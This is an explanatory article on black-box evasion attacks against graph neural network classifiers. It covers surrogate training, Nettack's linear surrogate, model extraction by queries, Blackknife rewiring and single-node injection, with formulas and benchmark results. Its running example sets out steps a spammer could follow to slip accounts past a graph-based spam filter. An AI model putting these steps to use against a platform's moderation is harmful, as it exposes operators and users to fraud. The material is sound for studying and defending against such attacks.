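# Black-box evasion attacks on graph neural networks: surrogate models and single-node injection

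## Graph neural networks and what the attacker can see and change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as people, products or scientific papers, and edges that link them. One of its most common uses is node classification, which assigns each node to one of several classes. The model predicts a node's class from the node itself and the nodes around it. Using the neighbours usually improves the predictions, but it also means that somebody with no control over a node may be able to change its predicted class by changing what it is connected to.

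Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have attributes. In a black-box evasion attack, the attacker attacks a model after it has been trained, without access to its parameters, the numbers set during training. The attacker commonly trains a substitute, called the surrogate model, designs the attack against it, and relies on the attack also working on the real model, called the victim model. The version that needs the fewest changes adds a single new node to the graph, often with a single edge.

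### Node classification and message passing

The operator of a social network might want to label every account as genuine or spam. The accounts are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two accounts that are in contact. Each account also has attributes, a row of numbers that describe it, such as its age or which words occur in its posts. Moderators check a few accounts by hand, and the model has to label the rest. There may be very few labelled nodes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 per class. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, that is 140 labels, or about 5% of the papers.

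Attributes alone often leave an account ambiguous. Its contacts help because connected nodes tend to be alike (the term for this is homophily), so a doubtful account surrounded by known spammers is probably spam too. GNNs exploit the tendency through message passing, one layer of which Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k-1)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

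Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the list of numbers that represents account $v$ after layer $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its contacts, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the account's attributes. AGGREGATE pools the contacts' numbers, for example by averaging them, and COMBINE merges the result with the account's own. After one layer, an account's representation also depends on its contacts' attributes, and after two it depends on those of their contacts as well. With $k$ layers, the attributes of accounts more than $k$ steps from $v$ have no effect on the prediction for $v$.

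One of the most popular GNNs, and the usual starting point for attacks, is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). With two layers it is

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\ \text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

- $X$ is the attribute matrix, with one row per account and one column per attribute.
- $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two accounts are in contact and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every account to itself and gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$.
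- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{D}_{ii} = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the number of account $i$'s contacts plus one.
- $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, which sets how much each neighbour counts.
- $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are weight matrices. They are the model's parameters.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to one.
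- $Z$ is the output, with one row per account and one column per class.

Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l \in \mathcal{Y}_L} \sum_f Y_{lf} \ln Z_{lf}$$

The outer sum runs over the labelled accounts $\mathcal{Y}_L$, and $Y_{lf}$ is 1 if account $l$ belongs to class $f$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore low when the model assigns a high probability to each labelled account's true class.

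The normalisation gives more weight to neighbours with few links. The entry of $\hat{A}$ for two linked accounts is one divided by the square root of the product of their $\tilde{D}$ values. If an account has three contacts, its own attributes get a weight of 1/4, or 0.25. A contact with no other links gets $1/\sqrt{4 \times 2}$, about 0.35, while a contact with 49 links gets $1/\sqrt{4 \times 50}$, about 0.07. The contact with one link counts five times as much as the contact with 49, and a newly opened account also has few links. Nothing in $\hat{A}$ is learned in training, so an outsider who has the graph and the attributes, and who knows that the model is a GCN, lacks only the two weight matrices.

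Other GNNs spread information differently. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the GAT in *Graph Attention Networks*, replacing the fixed weights in $\hat{A}$ with weights that the model learns to compute from the attributes of each pair of neighbours. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, separated prediction from spreading in a model named APPNP. A neural network first makes a prediction for each node from its attributes alone, and a procedure with no trainable parameters then spreads those predictions over the graph by personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps jumping back to its starting node.

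### Before training or after it

An evasion attack changes the graph after training and leaves the parameters as they are. A poisoning attack changes the data on which the operator then trains the model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, cover both with one objective:

$$\min_{\hat{G}} \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_u,\ y_u\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(G')\right)$$

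$G$ is the clean graph, $\hat{G}$ is the graph after the attacker's changes, and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. $V_t$ is the set of target nodes (the accounts whose predicted class the attacker wants to change), and $y_u$ is the class of target node $u$. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ falls as the prediction for $u$ gets worse. It can be the training loss with its sign reversed. Zügner and colleagues instead used the gap in log-probability between the original class and the best competing class. This gap is a form of the margin, which is the score for the true class minus the highest score for any other class. The model misclassifies the node when the margin is below zero.

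Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could rewrite the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues therefore set a budget $\Delta$:

$$\sum_u \sum_i \left|X_{ui} - \hat{X}_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv} - \hat{A}^{\text{atk}}_{uv}\right| \le \Delta$$

where $\hat{X}$ and $\hat{A}^{\text{atk}}$ are the attribute and adjacency matrices after the attack. When all entries are 0 or 1, as in their data, the first sum counts changed attributes and the second counts edges added or removed. A budget of one buys a single edge or a single attribute.

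The remaining symbol, $G'$, is the training graph, which differs between the two settings. In the transductive setting, the operator trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes, and withholds only their labels. In the inductive setting, the operator trains without the test nodes, and the model has to classify them when they appear later.

| Case | Training graph $G'$ | Graph at classification time |
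|---|---|---|
| Evasion, transductive | The whole clean graph $G$ | The changed graph $\hat{G}$ |
| Evasion, inductive | The training nodes and the edges among them | The changed graph $\hat{G}$ |
| Poisoning | The changed graph $\hat{G}$ | The changed graph $\hat{G}$ |

Veličković and colleagues used data sets of both kinds. On the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, they trained with access to the attributes of every paper, including the test papers. Their protein data consisted of 24 separate graphs from different human tissues, and they did not use the two test graphs in training.

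Researchers disagree somewhat about which combinations of attack and training setting make sense. Zügner and colleagues considered evasion unrealistic for ordinary node classification because the usual setting is transductive, so the operator trains on the whole graph, including the attacker's changes. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) start from much the same observation but conclude that evasion requires an inductive model, because an attacker who changes the graph after training makes the test graph differ from the training graph. They add that growing networks need inductive models anyway, since new papers join a citation network every day.

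Evasion experiments do not always keep the target nodes out of training. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, trained their victim models transductively on the clean graph, tested them on the changed graph, and then retrained them on the changed graph to measure poisoning. With a budget of one on Cora, Nettack (Zügner and colleagues) made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of target nodes as an evasion attack and 33.5% after retraining. The two settings therefore gave similar results, at least for an attack that edits existing edges. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, also define their evasion objective with a model trained on the original graph, so the injected node is new to the model but the target node need not be. An evasion result is weak evidence of how an attack would work on unseen accounts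 unless the target nodes were missing from training.

Whether evasion or poisoning is the more realistic threat depends mostly on how the operator runs the model. If a social network retrains its spam filter once a month and classifies accounts every hour, an evasion attacker has weeks to work against fixed parameters. Dai and colleagues consider poisoning often more practical, because so many graph tasks are transductive. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues for evasion, on the grounds that it is easier to have bots send friend requests on Facebook than to reach the company's training model. Tao and colleagues object specifically to poisoning by injected nodes, since existing methods assume that the fake nodes enter the training set with labels, and an outsider may not know how the operator assigns them. Chen and colleagues worry that the defender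 may not notice poisoning. When they gave the nodes of Cora random labels, a GCN still reached almost 100% training accuracy, so high training accuracy does not rule out a badly corrupted training graph. In an evasion setting, the defender at least has a clean graph for comparison.

### Editing the graph or adding to it

A graph modification attack changes edges or attributes of nodes that are already in the graph. A graph injection attack only adds nodes, with their own attributes and edges. Chen and colleagues write the graph after an injection as

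$$X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{atk}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{\text{atk}} \\ A_{\text{atk}}^\top & O_{\text{atk}} \end{bmatrix}$$

The blocks $X$ and $A$ are the original graph, unchanged. $X_{\text{atk}}$ holds the attributes of the new nodes, $A_{\text{atk}}$ holds their edges to existing nodes, and $O_{\text{atk}}$ holds the edges among the new nodes. With single-node injection, $X_{\text{atk}}$ has one row, $A_{\text{atk}}$ has one column, and $O_{\text{atk}}$ is a single zero. If the edge budget is also one, the attacker chooses only which existing account to link to and what attributes to give the new account.

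The attacker is fairly free to choose an injected node's attributes. Chen and colleagues limit the number of new nodes and the number of edges on each, and require every attribute value to lie between the smallest and largest entries of the original attribute matrix. Tao and colleagues use a similar range for continuous attributes, such as averaged word vectors. For discrete attributes, such as which words occur, they cap how many may be non-zero. Within those limits, the attacker can fill in the whole row. Under the budget of Zügner and colleagues, by contrast, each altered attribute of an existing node uses up part of $\Delta$. A budget of one injected node therefore allows a different amount of tampering than a budget of one edited edge, even though both appear as "1" in a results table.

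The usual argument for studying injection is that an attacker can open a new account more easily than he can change existing ones. To change a link between two existing accounts, or the profile of one, he needs control of those accounts or of the database behind them. Zügner and colleagues imagined a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to alter the prediction for another that he does not control. Dai and colleagues make the same comparison for online shops, where manipulating existing data means hacking servers or users, but anyone can register. Tao and colleagues add that one extra follower is hard to notice, unlike a sudden crowd of them.

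This seems mostly right, but the distinction between modification and injection doesn't exactly match what an attacker can and cannot do. A spammer who already owns accounts in the network can modify the graph without breaking into anything, by editing those accounts' profiles and sending requests from them. A new account, meanwhile, cannot create every kind of link on its own. It can usually follow someone without their consent, but needs their consent to become a friend.

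The direction of the link also matters. Kipf and Welling treated citations as undirected, so a new paper that cites an old one feeds information into the old paper's classification, even though nobody connected with the old paper did anything. Many benchmark experiments use the same convention. An operator could instead build the graph so that information flows to an account only from the accounts it follows. A new follower would then have no influence on the account it follows. Veličković and colleagues note that a GAT can handle such one-way edges.

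### What "black-box" leaves open

An attacker's knowledge of the spam filter comes in separate pieces, and having one does not imply having another:

- **The graph:** who is in contact with whom. On an open network much of this may be public.
- **The attributes:** the numbers that describe each account. An outsider may be able to read the posts and still not know how the operator turns them into numbers.
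- **The training labels:** which accounts the moderators marked as spam or genuine.
- **The model type:** whether the filter is a GCN, a GAT or something else.
- **The parameters:** the trained weights.
- **The outputs:** the label or the scores that the filter gives to an account, which an attacker might obtain through queries.

Authors mostly agree that a "white-box" attacker has the parameters and the training data, but they differ on which items a "black-box" or "grey-box" attacker has. A dash in the table means that the definition does not specify whether the attacker has that item.

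| Attacker has | Chen and colleagues, black-box | Ngo and colleagues, grey-box | Ngo and colleagues, black-box | Jin and colleagues, black-box | Dai and colleagues, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | yes | yes | – | yes | all or part |
| Attributes | yes | yes | – | yes | all or part |
| Training labels | yes | yes | no | no | possibly |
| Model type | no | not assumed | – | – | – |
| Parameters | no | no | no | no | no |
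| Outputs | no | – | – | yes, by query | possibly |

The first two columns describe nearly the same attacker, who has the training data, trains a surrogate on it and cannot access the victim model's parameters. Chen and colleagues call this black-box, while Ngo and colleagues call it grey-box. Even a single attack can get both labels. Jin and colleagues list Nettack as grey-box, and Dai and colleagues list it as black-box.

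Most of the confusion comes from the training labels. Jin and colleagues hold that an attack that needs them is not black-box. This is reasonable for the spam filter, because the moderators' decisions are internal records and may be harder to get than the list of who follows whom. The objection is weaker for a citation network, where anyone can look up a paper's field. Jin and colleagues' attacker has no labels but may query the model for its outputs, while Chen and colleagues' attacker has the labels but cannot query the model, so neither is strictly weaker than the other. The black-box definitions in the table all agree only that the parameters stay hidden. A success rate reported for a "black-box" attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the other five items the attacker had.

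## Training a surrogate model and attacking it

The attacker's surrogate model will have different weights from the spam filter, but both models learn from much the same accounts, and a change that fools one often fools the other (a later section covers when). The attacker can therefore treat his surrogate as a white box and test as many changes on it as he likes. The operator sees nothing until the final change goes live.

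### The procedure, step by step

The attacker first collects the parts of the graph he needs. For a two-layer GCN, these are mainly the accounts within two steps of the target node, the accounts he might link to it, and enough labelled accounts to train the surrogate on.

The attacker then trains the surrogate model as the operator would, by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the labelled accounts. Zügner and colleagues gave their surrogate the labels of 20% of the nodes, using half for training and half to decide when to stop. Ngo and colleagues also select surrogates on held-out labels. They then keep one surrogate per attack, whatever the victim model, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture.

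Next he needs a quantity to push up. Let $S$ be the surrogate's scores before the softmax, $t$ the target node and $y_t$ its class. The usual choice is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$J(A, X) = \max_{c \neq y_t} S_{tc} - S_{t y_t}$$

The surrogate misclassifies $t$ once $J$ is above zero. Leaving out the softmax doesn't change $J$, because taking the log-softmax only shifts all of a node's logits by the same amount, and the shift cancels in the difference. An attacker who doesn't know $y_t$ can use the surrogate's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, instead.

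Ordinary training keeps the graph fixed and uses gradients to change the weights. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and differentiates $J$ with respect to the entries of $A$ and $X$. One backward pass gives a gradient for every possible edge and every attribute. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) states the usual rule for choosing which edges to change. Missing edges with positive gradients are candidates to add, and existing edges with negative gradients are candidates to remove.

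The gradients only suggest candidates, because two accounts are either in contact or not. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the current graph, so it may poorly predict the effect of adding an edge, which changes a value from 0 to 1. Many attacks therefore flip only the most promising edge or attribute, recompute the gradients, and repeat until the budget runs out. Others allow fractional edge weights during the optimisation and round them at the end. In both cases the attacker has to rule out changes he cannot make, such as a link between two strangers.

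Finally, the attacker makes the changes in the real network by sending contact requests or editing a profile. The victim model uses the changed graph the next time it classifies the target node. If the attacker has made no queries, this is the first test of his attack on the victim model.

### Nettack's linear surrogate

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses a surrogate simple enough to make edge gradients unnecessary. They took the two-layer GCN and dropped the ReLU between its layers. The two weight matrices then stand side by side, and a single matrix $W$ can replace their product:

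$$Z' = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2XW\right)$$

This model still spreads information over two steps, but the graph and the learned weights no longer mix. $XW$ gives each account a row of class scores based on its attributes alone, and row $t$ of $\hat{A}^2$ holds the weight of each account in the prediction for $t$. The target node's scores are a weighted sum:

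$$S_t = \sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\,(XW)_u$$

In a full GCN, a new edge changes the ReLU's inputs for the accounts at both ends and, through the normalisation, for their contacts. Different entries may then fall below zero, so the attacker has to rerun that part of the network for each edge he considers. Without the ReLU, he can compute $XW$ once, because it does not depend on the edges, and then only has to recompute row $t$ of $\hat{A}^2$ for each candidate edge.

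Even that row is cheap to update. Writing $\tilde{d}_k$ for account $k$'s number of contacts plus one, its entries are

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t\,\tilde{d}_u}}\sum_k \frac{\tilde{A}_{tk}\tilde{A}_{ku}}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

The sum runs over the accounts that connect $t$ to $u$, with every account linked to itself. Adding an edge between $m$ and $n$ changes $\tilde{d}_m$, $\tilde{d}_n$ and the few terms that involve $m$ or $n$. Zügner and colleagues used this to update each entry in constant time, regardless of the graph's size.

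In a small example of the calculation, a spam account $t$ has two contacts, $a$ and $b$, which are also spammers and have no other links. Two genuine accounts, $g$ and $h$, are linked only to each other. With two classes, each row of $XW$ reduces to one number, the spam score minus the genuine score, which here is +1 for the spammers and −4 for the genuine accounts. The attacker considers adding an edge between $t$ and $g$.

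| Account | Score from attributes | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | +1 | 0.444 | 0.396 |
| $a$ | +1 | 0.340 | 0.265 |
| $b$ | +1 | 0.340 | 0.265 |
| $g$ | −4 | 0 | 0.168 |
| $h$ | −4 | 0 | 0.118 |
| **Margin of $t$** | | **1.12** | **−0.22** |

Changing one edge is enough to make the surrogate label $t$ as genuine. Part of the effect comes from $h$, which the attacker did not change. Removing the edge between $t$ and $a$ instead would lower the margin only to 1.00.

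Nettack makes this calculation for every edge it may change. It also finds the best attribute to change, which is easier because the scores are linear in $X$. If $c$ is the strongest competing class, adding attribute $i$ to account $u$ raises $J$ by

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\left(W_{ic} - W_{iy_t}\right)$$

The gradient therefore gives the exact effect of changing an attribute, as long as $c$ remains the strongest competitor. Nettack applies the edge or attribute change that raises $J$ most, then repeats the process on the new graph. It skips changes that would visibly distort the distribution of links per node or give a paper a word that rarely occurs with the words it already has.

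The exact scores do matter for edges. When Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient of each edge against the true change in the surrogate's loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. They also compared Nettack with an attack that follows gradients, and retrained a GCN after each attack. On a network of political blogs, the GCN still classified 41% of target nodes correctly after the gradient attack and 6% after Nettack. On Cora the gap was much smaller, 3% versus 1%.

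### How much of the graph the attacker needs

The evasion results from 2018 are now mostly of historical interest. Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes at a time in a version of Cora with 2,810 papers. They used only nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly, taking the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and twenty at random. For a GCN with fixed parameters, they plotted the resulting margins but gave no success rate. They called direct attacks, which change the target node's own edges and attributes, extremely successful. Even in the harder test, where they retrained the GCN on the changed graph, it misclassified almost every target node.

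Their budget was generous, though. It equalled the target node's number of links plus two, so for a paper with three citations, Nettack could remove all three and add two new ones. With a budget of one change, Ngo and colleagues got the 29.6% reported earlier. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the budget probably explains much of the gap.

Zügner and colleagues also tried influencer attacks, which leave the target node alone and change only five randomly chosen neighbours. These were far weaker than direct attacks. After retraining, the GCN still classified 67% of target nodes on Cora correctly, compared with 1% after direct attacks. Even adding random edges from the target node to nodes of other classes did more damage, leaving 61% correct. Access to the target's own links therefore mattered more than careful selection of changes elsewhere. This is relevant to injection because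 a new account that links directly to the target node also changes the target's own links.

All of this assumed that the attacker had the entire graph. In another experiment, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of Cora, trained the surrogate on that part, and applied the resulting changes to the full graph. Direct attacks still worked when Nettack was given 10% of the graph, while influencer attacks needed about 75% and more changes. In both cases, an attacker with the full graph needed the fewest changes.

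The visible 10% of the graph consisted of the papers closest to the target node, beginning with its direct neighbours and working outwards. A tenth of this graph is about 280 papers, and the average paper has fewer than six links, so the visible part probably contained most or all of what a two-layer GCN uses for the prediction. The experiment supports the claim that an attacker can succeed with a good view of the target's surroundings, but it is no evidence that a scattered 10% of the graph would be enough. Zügner and colleagues also trained the GCN on the changed graph, so these are poisoning results and provide only indirect evidence of how an evasion attacker with the same view would fare.

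### Getting labels from the victim model

Training a surrogate requires labels as well as a graph. If the moderators' labels are hidden, the attacker may still know some labels, since he knows which accounts he runs and can judge others by reading their posts. These labels record what an account really is, which may differ from what the filter predicts, and the attacker's aim is to change the filter's prediction.

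If the operator lets outsiders query the filter, they can train on its answers instead. This is model extraction. *ATOM* (2025), which proposes a way to detect it, describes an attacker who sees part of a social network through public profiles. He submits one account after another, together with its direct contacts, and uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. He then trains a model $\mathcal{M}'$ to reproduce the answers of the victim model $\mathcal{M}$:

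$$\min_{\mathcal{M}'}\ \mathbb{E}_{v \in V}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{M}(v), \mathcal{M}'(v)\right)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions for account $v$. This surrogate also learns the filter's mistakes, whereas training on true labels would not train it to reproduce them. The attacker uses the queries only to build the surrogate. A later section covers attacks that use queries to guide the search for a change.

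An attacker seems to need little information to extract a surrogate model. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defined seven cases by what the attacker knows, and combined queries that looked like normal nodes with whatever graph structure the attacker could see. The resulting surrogates made predictions similar to the victim's. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) studied large models pretrained on many graphs, and found that extraction still worked when the attacker saw only a small part of the training graphs, or only public graphs outside the training set.

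In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic figures, from twelve extraction attacks on ten data sets. They measure fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the surrogate and the victim model agree. On Cora, 54 queries gave a fidelity of 68.5%. About 2,000 queries raised it to 87.5%, and querying all 2,708 papers added only one more percentage point. Returning only the predicted class, without scores, barely helped the operator, as fidelity on Cora stayed at about 87%.

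### When the surrogate has the wrong architecture

An attacker who cannot see the model type has to guess it. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by pairing each of three victim architectures with each of three surrogate architectures. They used the GCN, the GAT and GraphSAGE, which samples a node's neighbours and learns how to combine them. On Cora the architecture mattered little, and even the worst mismatch reached a fidelity of 83.3%. Results were more mixed on the other three data sets: Computers, a network of products; OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes; and RomanEmpire, a graph built from Wikipedia text in which only 29% of edges join nodes of the same class.

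| Data set | Victim model | GCN surrogate | GAT surrogate | GraphSAGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | GCN | 75.8% | 60.5% | 45.9% |
| Computers | GAT | 76.1% | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| Computers | GraphSAGE | 60.7% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | GCN | 83.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | GAT | 44.9% | 80.7% | 90.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | GraphSAGE | 41.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |
| RomanEmpire | GCN | 63.1% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
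| RomanEmpire | GAT | 53.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| RomanEmpire | GraphSAGE | 38.5% | 47.9% | 92.3% |

The Computers rows are unreliable. With a GCN as the victim and GraphSAGE as the surrogate, the standard deviation over three runs was 27.8 points. In a related test, the GCN victims on this data set averaged about 45% accuracy, with a spread of 22 points. The low 45.9% may therefore be due as much to badly trained victim models as to the mismatch.

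The results on OGBN-Arxiv and RomanEmpire are much steadier, and they count against the common practice of using a GCN as the surrogate. A GCN surrogate matched the predictions of a GraphSAGE victim on only about 40% of nodes. A GraphSAGE surrogate was the best choice for five of the six victims on these two graphs, including some with a different architecture. So matching the victim's architecture is not always best, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim might do better starting with GraphSAGE, at least on graphs like these.

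However, high fidelity does not guarantee a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues compared predictions on ordinary graphs and did not test whether attacks designed on the surrogate also fooled the victim model. Their results on watermarks give some reason for caution. A watermark is a set of secret inputs for which the owner trains the model to give chosen answers, so that the owner can later recognise a stolen copy. On Computers, surrogates extracted from a model with one such watermark had a median fidelity of 84.3% but reproduced none of the secret answers. Two models can therefore agree on ordinary nodes and still react differently to unusual inputs, and a graph that an attacker has changed on purpose may well be one of them.

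### An attack with a one-hop view and no queries

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an evasion attack on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and edges. The attacker can neither query the victim model nor see the full graph. In the paper's IMDB data, for example, films are linked to actors and directors, and the victim model predicts each film's genre. For each target film, the attacker sees its links, the attributes of the linked actors and directors, and the film's true genre. He also knows a limited pool of other actors and directors he could link to the film, but not whom they have worked with. He never uses the victim model's outputs, even to tune his own settings.

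One film with a handful of links provides far too little data to train a classifier, so Gao and colleagues attack many nodes with one shared surrogate. They pick 10% of the films as target nodes, merge the visible links around them, and train the surrogate on these films' true genres. The surrogate is a GNN with a separate weight matrix for each edge type. Such a limited view of the graph can still be informative. A separate model given only direct links reached 91.8% test accuracy when assigning papers to research areas on ACM and 79.5% when assigning authors to research areas on DBLP, but only 56.4% on IMDB.

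Blackknife changes the graph by rewiring. Each rewiring removes one of the target node's links and adds another of the same type, so a film keeps its number of actors and its number of directors. To choose the links, Blackknife gives every candidate $i$ a selection score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the link to

$$w_i = b_i + (1 - 2b_i)\,s_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't. Raising $s_i$ gradually removes an existing link or gradually creates a missing one. Gradient ascent can then push up the same $J$ as before, after which Blackknife rounds the result to whole links. Two further terms in the objective favour new links between nodes with similar attributes, and neighbourhoods that a separately trained classifier takes for untouched ones.

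Gao and colleagues tested five victim models on each data set. They counted an attack as successful when it made the victim model misclassify a node it had previously classified correctly. The ranges below run from the most resistant victim model to the least resistant.

| Data set | One rewiring | Two rewirings | Three rewirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 23.5–39.3% | 54.0–68.5% | 74.2–84.3% |
| DBLP | 38.2–57.8% | 58.0–69.8% | 66.5–72.8% |
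| IMDB | 41.7–49.8% | 48.2–60.8% | 53.8–69.5% |

These are high rates for an attacker who knows so little. Blackknife also had the highest average in 41 of 45 comparisons with three other attacks that could change the same number of edges. Some of these rivals' results were strange, however, which weakens the comparison. RL-S2V's success rate against one victim model on IMDB fell from 27.0% to 10.0% when its budget increased, which suggests that it was poorly tuned. On ACM, another rival, HGAttack, clearly beat Blackknife against one victim at every budget, with 95.2% against 75.5% at the largest.

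Random rewiring is a more informative baseline. Against the victim model HGT, with three rewirings, Blackknife's success rate was 52.5 percentage points higher than that of random rewiring on ACM, 28.0 points higher on DBLP and 24.2 points higher on IMDB. Subtracting these margins from Blackknife's own rates gives random rewiring success rates of roughly 32%, 41% and 39%. The surrogate clearly helps, but on DBLP and IMDB random rewiring alone achieves more than half of Blackknife's success rate.

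Defences reduced the attack's success rate but did not stop it. On ACM, again with three rewirings, filtering out links between dissimilar nodes lowered the success rate only from 84.3% to 83.3%, while a detector trained to spot altered neighbourhoods lowered it to 64.7%. Gao and colleagues note that the surrogate cannot model defences that use parts of the graph the attacker cannot see.

They also acknowledge that Blackknife needs observations and true labels from a whole batch of target nodes, which makes it less useful to an attacker who can see only a few. For the spam filter, the mix of labels would matter as well as their number. Gao and colleagues chose their target nodes at random, which should give the surrogate examples of every class. A spammer who wants to disguise his own accounts knows their labels, but they are all "spam", and a surrogate trained on a single class cannot learn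 what separates spam from genuine accounts. He would also have to observe and label a fair number of genuine accounts.

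## How one injected node can change a prediction

Blackknife rewires existing links. An attacker who instead opens one new account and uses its single edge to connect to the target node can then choose only the new account's attributes.

### The problem in symbols

Tao and colleagues let the attacker add one node to the clean graph $G$. For a single target node $t$ with true class $y_t$, the problem is

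$$\max_{x,\,e}\ \mathbb{I}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')_t \neq y_t\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(G)\right), \quad \|e\|_0 \le \Delta$$

$G'$ is the graph with the new node. The vector $x$ holds the new node's attributes, and $e$ has a 1 for each existing node the new node links to and 0s elsewhere. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. $\|e\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $e$, so the edge budget $\Delta$ limits how many links the new node can have. This is an evasion attack because the operator trains on $G$ rather than $G'$.

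As described earlier, the continuous attributes in $x$ must stay within the range found in the original graph, and at most $K$ of its discrete attributes may be 1.

Later work has kept this set-up with small variations. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) also uses one injected node, but requires one of that node's edges to connect to the target node. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) has a harder goal, because the attacker wants the model to predict one particular wrong class rather than any wrong class.

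The attacker cannot optimise $\mathbb{I}$ directly because he doesn't know $\theta^*$. Also, $\mathbb{I}$ stays at 0 until the prediction flips, so he can't use it to tell which changes help. He therefore lowers the target node's margin on his surrogate model. If the surrogate is a two-layer GCN, the new node's attributes reach the target only if he links the new node to the target or to one of the target's neighbours.

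### From one pixel to one new node

The idea of allowing only one change comes from research on images. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change a single pixel to any colour. The search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and makes new ones by combining them at random. It keeps a new candidate only if it works better than the one it would replace. The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

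Altering one pixel changed the predicted class of 68.36% of test images from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels, and 16.04% of those from ImageNet, which are much larger. The Kaggle version includes images with added noise and other alterations. On the original CIFAR-10, in a more restricted test, the rates were between 22.6% and 35.2%, depending on the network.

Most earlier attacks on images changed many pixels slightly. Su and colleagues limited how many pixels could change, but not how much each could change. Node injection is much like this, except that the attacker chooses a new node's edges and attributes instead of a pixel's position and colour. Graphs should be easier to attack, though, because a single node can make up a larger share of the model's input. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, whereas if an attacker adds a contact to an account that has two, a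 GCN layer averages only four inputs, which are the account itself, its two original contacts and the new one.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) present the attack in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* as the first to add nodes to a graph to fool a GCN. They used three fake nodes to attack a single target and got the class they wanted 90% of the time on average.

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that changes one node already in the graph instead of injecting a new one. In its hypothetical example, a malicious user joins Twitter, behaves normally for a while and then publishes a carefully worded post. The post changes the attributes of his own account, which causes the model to misclassify another user's account. In the experiments, the attacker could change about 1% of the possible words,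 which is 14 words on Cora and 37 on Citeseer. He chose them using gradients from a model assumed to be similar to the victim model.

| Node whose attributes the attacker changes | GCN accuracy, Cora | GCN accuracy, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| A random node within reach, but not a neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% |
| A random node within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% |
| The target's neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% |
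| The target node itself | 53.4% | 23.4% |

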